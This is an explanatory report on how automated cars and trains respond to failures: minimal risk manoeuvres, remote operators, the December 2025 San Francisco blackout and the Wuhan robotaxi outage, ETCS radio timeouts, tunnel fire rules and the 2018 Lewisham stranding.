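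The table shows that these harms occur but not how common they are. Five of its 11 entries come from a single hearing, and one concerns a food delivery robot. Three describe roughly the opposite fault, where cars moved when they should have stayed still or kept away. One drove away from police officers, another crept forward during a police stop, and others drove through emergency scenes. The table does not record how many fallback stops passed without incident, or what would have happened if the cars had kept driving. Press reports seldom establish whether a car stopped because of a fault, because it had left its ODD or because it was hesitating.

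Another entry concerns a crash in October 2023, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and a driverless car operated by Cruise then dragged the pedestrian while pulling over. Tandon and colleagues note that the full facts did not come out at first. The manoeuvre caused the harm from the dragging, not the place where the car ended up. If the car had stopped in its lane and stayed there, it would not have dragged the pedestrian towards the kerb.

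The crash is consistent with Smith's preference for stopping outside the lane, because his expected condition takes the driving environment into account. When a person is under the car, it should stay still wherever it is. But the crash shows that a preference for the shoulder is dangerous in a system that cannot tell when to set it aside. Similarly, Brettin and colleagues would not call a stop a minimal risk manoeuvre if the car makes it without analysing its surroundings. Such a stop may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other manoeuvre. To minimise risk, a car has to examine its environment and estimate the risk of what it is about to do.

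The risk after the stop depends on how other drivers react. In a simulator study published by CEDR, the organisation of European road directors, 81 people in Austria, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom came upon a vehicle stopped on a motorway, in the first or second lane or near an exit, in varying weather and traffic. Most tried to pass it safely, but some slowed to walking speed and tried to make contact with the person inside. On a real motorway, that would put a second obstacle in the path of fast traffic. These reactions point to a hazard but don't show how often it would lead to a crash, and people may act differently in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt.

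### Frequency, position and time

Ranking stopping places from worst to best is not enough to judge a system, because the manoeuvre can be dangerous as well as the position. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different degrees of degradation. It also proposes a test of whether a condition is acceptable. According to the summary in *Automated vehicles*, the test combines how often the system performs minimal risk manoeuvres, how risky the resulting position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation.

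British guidance adds the risk of getting there. BSI advises carmakers to choose the manoeuvre and the stopping place as a pair, so that their combined risk is as low as possible, and to let the choice depend on the event that triggered it. A simple formula can hold all of these factors:

*R* = *N* × (*m* + *r* × *t*)

Here *R* is the total risk over some distance driven, *N* the number of fallback stops in that distance, *m* the one-off risk of each manoeuvre, *r* the risk per minute in the stopped position and *t* the number of minutes the car stays there.

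To show how the factors interact, suppose that a stopped car faces 10 units of risk per minute in a traffic lane and 1 unit per minute on the shoulder. These units and figures are invented, and the example leaves out the manoeuvre for now (*m* = 0).

| System | Stops per 100,000 km | Position | Minutes until resolved | Risk per stop | Risk per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Lane | 2 | 20 | 20 |
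| B | 1 | Shoulder | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 5 | Lane | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| D | 1 | Lane | 30 | 300 | 300 |

System A stops in the lane, which is more dangerous than the shoulder, but it carries only a third of the risk of system B because its car is gone after two minutes, while B's stands on the shoulder for an hour. The risks would be equal if A took six minutes to clear the lane. System C clears the lane as quickly as A but stops five times as often, which makes it riskier than B. System D also stops in the lane but takes as long to clear it as many people would expect after a breakdown, and it has the highest risk of the four.

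The ranking of A and B could reverse, because a stop may also carry a one-off risk. The first drivers to reach a car that has just stopped in their lane have the least warning. If that adds 50 units to each stop in the lane, A rises from 20 to 70 and B becomes the safer system at 60. If the extra 50 units come instead from crossing two lanes with damaged sensors to reach the shoulder, B rises to 110 and A stays at 20. A carmaker defending a stop in the lane therefore needs evidence about the moment of stopping as well as the minutes that follow.

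How much riskier the lane is than the roadside also depends on the road. *Automated vehicles* considers a stop in a motorway lane generally unsafe, because the traffic is moving so much faster than the stopped car. In towns the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary cars. If a lane in a town were only twice as risky per minute as the roadside, a 30-minute stop in the lane would carry the same risk as an hour at the side, again leaving out the manoeuvre. On the motorway in the table, it would take only six minutes in the lane to equal that hour. A shoulder that is quiet when the car arrives can also become dangerous as traffic changes.

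A system can also reduce its number of stops by driving on when it should have stopped. This would improve its result under the formula, which counts only the risk of stopping. The frequency of stops is therefore a fair measure only alongside the system's crash record while driving.

A ranking of stopping places leaves out how long it will take somebody to resolve the stop, and the vehicle may have little control over that. A stop in a given lane could be acceptable if help arrives in two minutes but unacceptable if it takes thirty. Many cars may also need help at once, as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 showed.

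*Automated vehicles* applies this reasoning to whether the car should use a road at all. If a fallback would leave the car in an unacceptable position, the ODD should probably exclude that stretch of road, even though the ADS can drive it. For example, a car that can drive through a long tunnel might still have to take another route because the tunnel has no shoulder and nobody could reach a car stopped inside quickly enough.

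## Who gets a stopped car moving again, and what if hundreds stop at once?

A car stopped in a bad place creates more risk the longer it stays there, so somebody has to decide quickly whether it can move. *Automated vehicles* studies this decision for privately owned cars and assumes that a remote operator, a trained person who works from the car's cameras and data, normally has to make it.

### What the operator has to decide

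The right decision depends on why the car stopped. *Automated vehicles* lists nearly 30 reasons and sorts them into three groups:

- **Failures within the operational design domain (ODD).** These include a crash, a hardware or software fault, a lost radio connection, and changes on the road such as flash ice or fog.
- **Reaching or passing the limits of the ODD.** For example, the car leaves its ODD and the driver does not take over.
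- **Events the designers did not allow for.** These include misbehaving passengers and combinations of events that seemed too unlikely to plan for.

The operator can leave the car where it is, let it rejoin traffic, have it "limp" to a better place, or send someone to remove it. A car that stopped because of heavy rain can rejoin traffic when the rain eases, but one with a failed power supply might get stranded again further on.

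Moving the car can also make things worse. A car moving slowly from a motorway lane to the shoulder may lose its connection halfway, or swerve because of the original fault. Drivers who are used to the car being stationary may not expect it to set off. Sometimes staying and moving both carry more risk than people would accept, but the operator still has to choose one.

The operator also sees the scene mainly through the stranded car's sensors, which may have failed. The work alternates between long quiet spells and sudden demands, which makes mistakes more likely. The paper calls the arrangement paradoxical, because engineers automated driving largely to remove human error and now pass the hardest cases back to a human.

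They worked through five of the reasons as trees of yes-or-no questions, in two sessions with at most eight experts. In many branches, the car ended up temporarily back in traffic, sometimes with a partly defective automated driving system (ADS), and the operator was responsible for it. The trees don't include probabilities, so they show what an operator could face but not how often.

### Who may end a minimal risk condition

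The rules that *Automated vehicles* compares give different answers.

| Rule | Who may end the condition | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The ADS, an operator in the car, a remote operator, or a combination | Confirm that the cause of the stop has gone |
| Germany | The technical supervisor, with the ADS | Approve a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes, or suggest another if the car asks for one |
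| Switzerland | The remote operator, with the ADS | Approve or choose a proposed manoeuvre; if the ADS cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may do so |
| ISO 23793-1 | A human, always | Interact with the system before it resumes |

The EU rule would let a car resume driving after a self-check, whereas ISO 23793-1, the 2024 standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, would not. A self-check takes no staff time, but it may rely on the same faulty part that caused the stop. Human approval guards against that, but a person must decide for every stopped car. The Swiss rule is the most demanding for a large fleet, because if a hundred cars could not move themselves, drivers would have to reach every one.

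All of these rules cover returning a healthy car to traffic in more detail than dealing with a damaged one. *Automated vehicles* found no provisions on removing a car whose fault persists. The rules also don't cover partial failures, such as a car that drives normally but has lost its backup power supply. The EU requires instructions for taking over after the stop, but leaves the manufacturer to write them in the operating manual.

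### Remote assistance and remote driving

J3016 distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the ADS information or advice so that a driverless trip can continue, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

Only remote driving can transfer the fallback duty, because J3016 defines remote driving as performing some or all of the driving task, the fallback, or both. A remote assistant who tells a car that a junction is clear does neither, and the ADS still decides whether to act on the advice. If no advice comes, a Level 4 ADS has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

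Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff answer questions from the cars but do not continuously watch them, and that the ADS can reject their advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports one exception, a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents and could move a stopped car.

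Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven US companies. The low limit makes sense given the delay on the connection. Companies told the senator's office that their average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.3 m at 16 km/h and nearly 11 m at 130 km/h.

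Advice can cause harm too, even though the adviser has no fallback duty. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Yet all seven companies assured the senator's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operators to guide or drive a car only where it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. Nobody can guarantee a mobile connection, since the carmaker does not control the masts, but under this proposal the car would still have a fallback if the connection failed. Operators could take the car outside the ODD of its ADS, but only where it could still perform the manoeuvre without them. Brettin and colleagues would consider exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

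Their proposal also conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which makes the minimal risk manoeuvre a function of the ADS, not of a dedicated system. Another difficulty is that German law requires a driverless car to put itself into a risk-minimising state when it reaches its limits. Brettin and colleagues point out that a car that calls a remote operator and carries on may not meet this requirement.

The proposal deals with failed connections but does not directly cover what happened in San Francisco, where the connection worked but nobody was free to answer.

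### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo designs its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars did this more than 7,000 times that day. Sometimes, however, a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

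Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some signals were dark from noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers began to slow. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

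By then the stopped cars had affected the emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed in the same proceeding, describes three cases from fire department records:

- At the burning substation itself, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on its way and arrived 40 minutes late.
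- A Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher rang the company's emergency hotline at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

While that dispatcher waited, the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about the same blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 pm and 8 pm, and one lasted 53 minutes.

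SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them. The agency considers its count of blocked transport a serious undercount, because staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. Reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending a service prevents new trips but doesn't move cars already stuck at junctions.

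#### What the numbers show

Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that, by the regulator's definition, lasted at least two minutes and needed outside help to end. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

Some later accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, gives a similar figure in its summary of a city hearing in March. The disclosed figures average about two stops per car for 829 cars.

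The figure of 1,593 is also an imperfect measure of the confirmation problem because, as Waymo pointed out, it may include cars held up by congestion or by other drivers. It is a poor measure of the harm, too, because Waymo did not disclose how long the stops lasted beyond the two-minute minimum. At the March hearing, company representatives again declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA.

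#### Explanations and changes

In the first days, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo itself blamed the backlog of requests.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had already reached a similar view. He told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars, because the company could not handle so many requests at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

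In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that if a car waiting for advice pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4. This extends his objection to counting any stop in a lane as a success. He also suspects that the queue was handled poorly. Pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one car could depend on freeing another first, and a system that treats each car as a separate case will not find the right order.

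Koopman's diagnosis explains why the delays grew, but Smith's better explains why they mattered. On paper, a Level 4 car never hands its fallback duty to a remote assistant. But if the car just waits at the junction until a person answers, that person holds part of the duty in practice, though nobody assigned it. Companies have since told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. Such a time limit on unanswered requests would return the duty to the car.

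To reduce the backlog, Waymo has set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. The company also told the March hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize urgent problems. It would not say when it would have more capacity.

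A 2024 state law also requires that by 1 July 2026 companies give emergency crews a phone line that reaches a human within 30 seconds, according to KQED. The line helps a fire crew report a blocked street, but it does not guarantee that anyone can move the car.

### How a backlog grows

A simple calculation shows how quickly a queue can get out of hand. The figures are invented for illustration.

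Suppose cars send 60 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 20. After ten minutes, the staff have answered 200 of the 600 requests, and 400 are waiting. If no more come in, the staff need another 20 minutes to clear the queue, and the last car waits that long.

In general, if requests arrive at a rate *λ* and staff answer them in order at a lower rate *μ*, a car that asks for help *t* minutes into the surge waits

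*W* = (*λ* − *μ*) × *t* / *μ*

minutes. Here that is 2*t*, so every minute of surge adds two minutes to the wait of the next car to ask. The table compares three ways of reducing the delay.

| Case | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Length of surge | Cars waiting at the end | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 20 | 10 min | 400 | 20 min |
| Twice the staff | 60 | 40 | 10 min | 200 | 5 min |
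| Half the requests | 30 | 20 | 10 min | 100 | 5 min |
| Earlier end to the surge | 60 | 20 | 3 min | 120 | 6 min |

Halving the requests cuts the longest wait as much as doubling the staff does, and leaves half as many cars standing in the street. This favours Waymo's decision to have its cars request help less often in a blackout, provided they make good decisions at junctions without it. The last row supports Koopman's point about acting early. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the rise in requests and the end of the service.

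The calculation leaves out any extra work that waiting cars create, which is what causes Smith's "spiraling delays". If the 400 waiting cars block others, and the blocked cars send 15 new requests a minute, the queue shrinks by only five a minute and takes 80 minutes to clear instead of 20.

If staff answer requests for help strictly in the order they arrive, a car blocking an ambulance may wait behind hundreds of cars that aren't blocking anyone.

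### When one cause stops many cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, but outsiders cannot check because none of the seven companies would tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff step in.

Suppose, again for illustration, that each car needs help 1% of the time and that the cars' problems are independent. On average, 30 of the 3,000 cars need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. Seventy is more than seven standard deviations above that average, so 70 assistants would almost never all be busy.

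During a power cut, the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. If one in ten of the 829 cars in the blacked-out area had asked for help at the same moment, there would have been 83 requests, too many for 70 people to handle at once even if they had no other work. A surge like this could leave the average rate of requests over a year almost unchanged, yet make the fallback fail on the evening when the city most needed clear streets.

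An event that stops many cars at once can also weaken the backup they need. The San Francisco power cut affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company had begun recalling cars at about 3 pm. The city's emergency dispatchers, who had to chase Waymo by phone, received about 40% more calls than on an average day.

Other fleets have since stopped for different reasons. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The local police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A recorded message in one car mentioned a "network issue", according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and a professor at Tongji University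 thought a communication breakdown was the more likely cause. At the end of April, Baidu had still not commented on the cause, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

The Chinese authorities responded by limiting the size of fleets. They reportedly stopped issuing new permits, which kept companies from adding cars, starting pilot projects or entering new cities (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). They later resumed issuing permits in some cities after a safety review (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*).

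San Francisco had a smaller repeat on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars ran out of charge in the traffic after a fireworks display and blocked streets, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Remote advice cannot move a car with an empty battery, so tow trucks have to reach it through the same traffic.

Adding more of the same backup does not help if one event can disable or overload all of it. *Automated vehicles* draws this lesson from nuclear power, where adding identical parts cannot make safety systems reliable enough, so operators use emergency diesel generators of different designs. For a robotaxi fleet, the equivalent would be several ways of clearing a junction that do not all depend on the same people, network or power supply. A car could cross or pull over on its own, a remote assistant could guide it, or a police officer at the scene could move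 it.

Even if every car pulls over correctly, there may not be enough room, since a shoulder that is safe for one car may not hold twenty. Clearing them then becomes a problem for the whole city. In February 2026, San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, asked the state to make companies prepare for this by writing emergency plans scaled to their fleet size, consulting local agencies on the plans and testing them in joint exercises.

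## Who stops a train when its automation fails, and when should it keep going?

Railway signalling usually keeps other trains out of the stretch of track a stopped train occupies, whereas a robotaxi that stops in a lane depends on the drivers behind it to notice. Railways can therefore make stopping their standard response to a failure and let machines carry it out. A person then decides when the train may move again. But stopping is the wrong response to a fire in a tunnel, and it becomes dangerous when a crowded train is stuck between stations for too long.

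### How a train stops without being told to

A fail-safe railway is built so that a train needs a continuing supply of something, such as air pressure or permission, to keep moving. If the supply ends for any reason, the train stops. The principle works in four layers:

1. **Brakes.** On a conventional train, compressed air in a pipe along the whole train holds the brakes off. If the pipe leaks or the train comes apart, the pressure falls and the brakes apply.
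2. **Train detection.** Many lines pass a weak electric current through the rails. A train's wheels short-circuit it, and the signal behind the train turns red. A power failure has the same effect, so the system treats a track it knows nothing about as occupied.
3. **Movement authority.** A train has permission to run only as far as a certain point. ETF's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019) defines this "end of authority" as the location to which the train may move and where its target speed is zero. If no further permission arrives, the train has to stop there.
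4. **Onboard protection.** A computer on the train continually predicts how quickly the train could slow down. If the train is about to exceed its speed or distance limit, the computer commands the brakes, as the European Railway Agency explains, without waiting for the driver.

Trains need the last two layers because they take so long to stop. The EU's rules for locomotives and passenger trains (EUR-Lex, 2025) allow a high-speed train up to 3,650 m for an emergency stop from 300 km/h, which is farther than any driver can see ahead. A stop over that distance takes nearly a minute and a half, at an average deceleration of about 0.95 m/s², less than a quarter of the 4 m/s² in the car rules.

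Under the same rules, an emergency stop command must cut power to the motors in less than two seconds and block any release of the brakes until somebody cancels the command. Manufacturers must also calculate the stopping distance assuming the worst single fault in the brake system. A stopped train without power must stay still indefinitely on a 4% slope, with chocks under the wheels if necessary.

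The drawback of this design is that a harmless fault can also stop a train and keep it there. In November 2017 a faulty component applied the brakes of a London Overground train just short of Peckham Rye station, and the driver could not release the brakes. About 450 people were on board. *Report 16/2018* (2018), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how the driver then began to evacuate passengers onto track that was still electrically live. The brakes had stopped the train, as they were designed to do when they failed, and the danger came from the evacuation. EU rules require every brake to have a device that releases or isolates it even when the train has no energy left, so that another train can tow the stranded one away.

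### What happens when the radio goes silent

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the common European system for onboard protection and for movement authorities, which permit a train to travel as far as a given point. In its radio-based form, a trackside computer called the radio block centre sends each train its authority, so the train has to react in some way if the messages stop.

A setting called T_NVCONTACT fixes how long it waits. The European Railway Agency's *T_NVCONTACT* defines it as the maximum time, in seconds, without a safe message from the radio block centre before the train reacts. The infrastructure manager, the organisation that runs the track, sets this time and chooses one of three reactions, which the European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, lists:

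| Reaction | What the train does | How it gets moving again |
|---|---|---|
| Train trip | Makes an emergency stop | The signaller authorises a restart |
| Service brake | Brakes normally | The brakes release if a valid message arrives in time; otherwise the train stops and needs a new authority |
| No reaction | Carries on | It does not need to restart unless it reaches the end of its authority |

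Under the option of no reaction, the train still has its last movement authority. The onboard computer will still stop it at the end of that authority, on track that the signalling has reserved for it. But if a lorry gets stuck on a level crossing 5 km ahead, the radio block centre cannot shorten the authority of a train it cannot reach by data link.

The waiting time involves a similar trade-off. If it were set to 20 seconds, for example, a train at 300 km/h would travel about 1.7 km before reacting. A shorter wait would reduce that distance, but more trains would stop because of brief gaps in coverage. The reaction does not apply in places that the infrastructure manager has identified as radio holes, where no messages are expected.

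If the service brake stops the train before a new authority arrives, the system shortens the old one to end at the train's current position. The driver may not go further until the signaller gives permission. After a trip, the signaller must decide whether the train can move, whether it needs restrictions such as a lower speed, and which stop orders to withdraw.

The machine may therefore stop the train without the controller's approval, but after a trip it may not restart the train by itself. This is stricter than the EU rule for automated cars, which allows a restart after a self-check. The stricter rule is practical on a railway because a waiting train is normally protected from the trains behind it.

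Some failures do not justify a stop. The handbook lets a train with no working headlights continue in good visibility to the nearest place where they can be repaired. In the dark, it needs a portable white light on the front or formal instructions from the signaller. A train with a broken horn may also continue, but its driver must be ready to stop before any level crossing where the horn is required.

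### Who handles an emergency at each grade of automation

IEC 62290, an international standard for urban rail, divides train operation into five grades of automation (GoA). It assigns the tasks of driving, watching the track, operating the doors and dealing with emergencies separately, so a system can take over one task while a person keeps another.

| Grade | Who drives | Who detects and manages emergencies |
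|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | The driver, on sight | The driver |
| GoA 1 | The driver, with a system supervising the train | The driver |
| GoA 2 | The system, with a driver in the cab watching the track | The driver |
| GoA 3 | The system, with an attendant on the train | The attendant |
| GoA 4 | The system, with no staff on the train | The system, staff in the operations control centre, or both |

Up to GoA 3, a person on board is responsible for handling emergencies, even when the system drives the train. An attendant at GoA 3 need not sit in the cab or watch the track, but must deal with smoke, a derailment or an evacuation. At GoA 4, the standard allows the system and the control centre to divide this responsibility in different ways, so each line's operator has to decide which of them does what.

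At GoA 2, automatic train operation accelerates and brakes the train to keep to the timetable, while a separate system, ETCS, enforces the limits. According to the European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, automatic train operation does not command the emergency brake. Brettin and colleagues proposed a similar separation for remotely operated cars.

If the automatic driving system fails, the driver's display shows the failure and, if possible, a warning sounds for five seconds. The driver is then responsible for following the procedures set by the supplier and the train company. The train does not have to stop, because a qualified person is already in the cab and watching.

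A GoA 2 driver has much the same role as the driver of a Level 2 car. But if the driving automation fails and the train driver does nothing, ETCS still works and will brake the train before it passes the end of its movement authority, the stretch of track reserved for it. A Level 2 car has no reserved stretch of road.

At GoA 4 there is nobody in the cab to take over. If the driving system fails between stations, the protection system can still keep the train a safe distance from others, but the control centre must restart the train remotely or send someone to it.

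Unattended trains run mainly on metros. On EU main lines, the rolling-stock rules in EUR-Lex's April 2025 text specify the connection between a train and automatic operation only up to GoA 2, so a company that wanted to run a main-line train without staff (GoA 4) would have no common specification for that connection. The same text lists radio remote control by staff among its signalling interfaces, but only for shunting, which means moving vehicles around in yards and stations.

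### Why a burning train should leave the tunnel

A fire reverses the usual rule. If a train stops in a tunnel, smoke collects around the passengers and firefighters may have to travel kilometres to reach them. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014), which covers safety in railway tunnels, makes the right response depend on where the train is:

- If a dangerous defect appears outside a tunnel, the train should stop before entering.
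- If an incident occurs inside, the train should drive out or continue to the next evacuation and rescue point, a place with water for firefighting and a way for passengers to reach safety.

The boundary is less sharp for a fast train. EU rules allow a high-speed train 1,500 m for an emergency stop from 200 km/h. If such a train detected a fire 1,000 m before the tunnel entrance, braked immediately and used the full distance, it would stop 500 m inside the tunnel, which is the outcome the rule is meant to prevent.

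To drive out, the train must keep working while it burns. The rules for rolling stock and for tunnels set matching requirements for two categories of passenger train:

| Category | What must keep working during the fire | For how long | Greatest distance to the next rescue point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brakes | 4 minutes | 5 km |
| B | Brakes and motors | 15 minutes at 80 km/h or more | 20 km |

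At 80 km/h, a category B train covers exactly 20 km in 15 minutes, so the figures leave no margin in the worst case. If a fire starts just after the train passes a rescue point and the next is 20 km away, the train has to average 80 km/h from the moment the fire begins to threaten its equipment. At 60 km/h it would need 20 minutes. Bane NOR, which manages Norway's railway network, assumes in its tunnel requirements that a train can drive out of a 20 km tunnel with a fire on board.

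A category A train would have to average 75 km/h to cover 5 km in four minutes. Its test covers the brakes but not the motors, so if the fire disables the motors, the train can only coast. For this reason, category A trains may use lines with longer gaps between rescue points only when they carry no passengers.

A train that is supposed to keep moving during a tunnel fire still needs working brakes so that the driver can stop it at the right place. But where brakes apply automatically when a pipe or cable fails, a fire that burns through one could stop the train inside the tunnel. Designers therefore have to keep the fire from triggering the brakes until the train is out.

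Passengers must also be protected while a burning train keeps moving. In a category B train, they move away from the burning section, and fire barriers or equivalent systems must contain the heat and smoke for at least 15 minutes. Once the train has stopped, its doors must let everyone leave within three minutes without their luggage.

These requirements do not cover every fire. According to the Slovenian standards body SIST (2012), EN 50553, the European standard for testing whether a burning train can keep running, distinguishes fires too small to matter, fires in which engineers can reasonably expect the train to continue, and exceptional fires in which nobody can give complete assurance that it will. SIST adds that the EU's running requirement covers only fires in technical areas and equipment, but the standard also gives guidance on fires that start among the passengers.

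If the train cannot continue, the tunnel has to give passengers an escape route. New tunnels longer than 1 km need either exits to the surface at least every 1,000 m or passages to a neighbouring tunnel tube at least every 500 m. With passages 500 m apart, a passenger midway between two of them would have to walk about 250 m.

### Why a driver may override the passenger alarm

EU rules for passenger trains make the passenger alarm's effect depend on where the train is. A passenger who sees smoke will probably pull the alarm, and if it always stopped the train, one frightened person could strand everyone in a tunnel.

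When the train is standing at a platform or leaving one, the alarm applies the brakes directly, and the driver can cancel the braking only after the train has stopped completely. There is little reason to keep going, because the emergency may well be a person caught in a door, and a platform is a good place to get help.

Anywhere else, the alarm first alerts the driver. If the driver does not acknowledge it within about ten seconds, the train begins to brake automatically. The driver may override the braking at any time and continue to a station, the end of the tunnel or another place where people can get out safely.

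The ten seconds are similar to the warning time that UN Regulation 157 gives a car driver, and in both cases the vehicle stops if the driver does not respond. However, the car driver must take over the driving, while the train driver must judge whether stopping here would do more harm than going on. The system treats a driver who does not respond as unable to make that judgement. If the alarm system is out of order, pulling the alarm must apply the brakes directly, without giving the driver a chance to decide.

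An unattended train has no driver to decide whether to stop or keep going, so its operator must either program it to continue to the next station or have control-room staff answer the alarm within seconds. The second option requires a reliable connection and enough staff to answer several alarms at once.

### Lewisham, March 2018

A train can also be in danger without a fire. The EU tunnel rules define a prolonged stop as an unplanned one of more than ten minutes without a fire or crash. They warn that such a stop, though not a threat in itself, may lead to panic and to passengers leaving the train on their own initiative. Passengers did so outside a tunnel, near Lewisham station in south-east London, on 2 March 2018.

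The Rail Accident Investigation Branch reconstructed the evening in *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019). Trains there draw electricity from a third rail beside the track. Ice on that rail left one train barely able to move out of the station, and a second train had to wait behind it at a red signal.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:32 | The driver of the first train reports trouble drawing power |
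| 17:34 | The signaller sets a route for the second train to follow it |
| 17:37 | The second train stops at the signal outside the station |
| 17:55 | The signalling manager tells a train service manager in the control centre that trains are stuck |
| 18:10 | Station staff report that the first train has cleared the platform |
| 18:15 | The control centre's incident controller learns of the problem |
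| 18:41 | The driver of the second train reports that a passenger has climbed out |
| 18:44 | Controllers switch off the power around the second train |
| 21:36 | Power returns |

The signalling worked, so the second train stopped at the red signal and did not hit the first. But it stood across a junction, and the train behind it blocked another junction. Within 18 minutes, ten trains were at a standstill.

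Passengers on the second train had no toilets, and many were standing. When the first of them climbed out, the third rail was live and another train had passed alongside two minutes earlier. More than 30 people eventually left that train of their own accord, and others left at least two more trains. Nobody was seriously injured.

#### Who was supposed to act

The national guidance suggested treating a train as stranded if it was unlikely to move within 10 to 15 minutes, or if it would move only after an unacceptable time (the suggested figure was 30 minutes). Network Rail, which runs the track, had a procedure for stranded trains that did not specify who should make this decision. The train company Southeastern had its own instruction, which gave the decision to the incident controller and allowed about 15 minutes.

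By that measure, somebody should have decided by about 17:52. The incident controller, who had the duty to decide, did not hear of the problem until 18:15, 38 minutes after the second train stopped. The signalling manager had spoken to the control centre three times before then, but to train service managers, whose job was to keep the timetable running. RAIB identified informal communication through the wrong channels as one of the factors.

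The signallers could also have brought the second train in under a procedure called emergency permissive working, by authorising its driver to pass the red signal and enter the platform once the first train was far enough ahead. They may have been able to do this from about 18:10, but they didn't start discussing it until more than 20 minutes later. The signalling manager was explaining the plan to the incident controller when the alarm came in that a passenger was on the track.

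That procedure deliberately overrides a fail-safe signal, so it risks a collision, though a low speed and a warned driver can reduce that risk. Keeping the signal at red carried a different risk, which grew as the passengers became more desperate. The formula used above for stopped cars assumed a constant risk per minute, but on a crowded train the sixtieth minute is probably much more dangerous than the fifth.

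Passengers could also end the safe state by opening the doors and leaving without permission. Under EU rules, each passenger door needs an emergency release that works below 10 km/h, or at any speed if opening the door takes at least two actions. Locking people in would be worse if there were a fire, so the railway has to persuade them to stay. RAIB concluded that the passengers' motivation to leave eventually outweighed the encouragement to stay on board.

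Once people were on the track, controllers could not restore the power the trains needed to move. Passengers still on board had more reason to get out as the lights and loudspeakers drained the trains' batteries. The trains stood for around four and a half hours. For comparison, EU rules require emergency lighting to last 90 minutes on trains designed for less than 250 km/h.

#### What changed afterwards

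RAIB made five recommendations. One was that Network Rail and Southeastern should get better at identifying and managing stranded trains in good time. The rail regulator ORR (2020) recorded it as implemented that December, although RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* (2022) still listed it as awaiting a response. RAIB also wanted signallers to have more training and practice in rarely used emergency rules.

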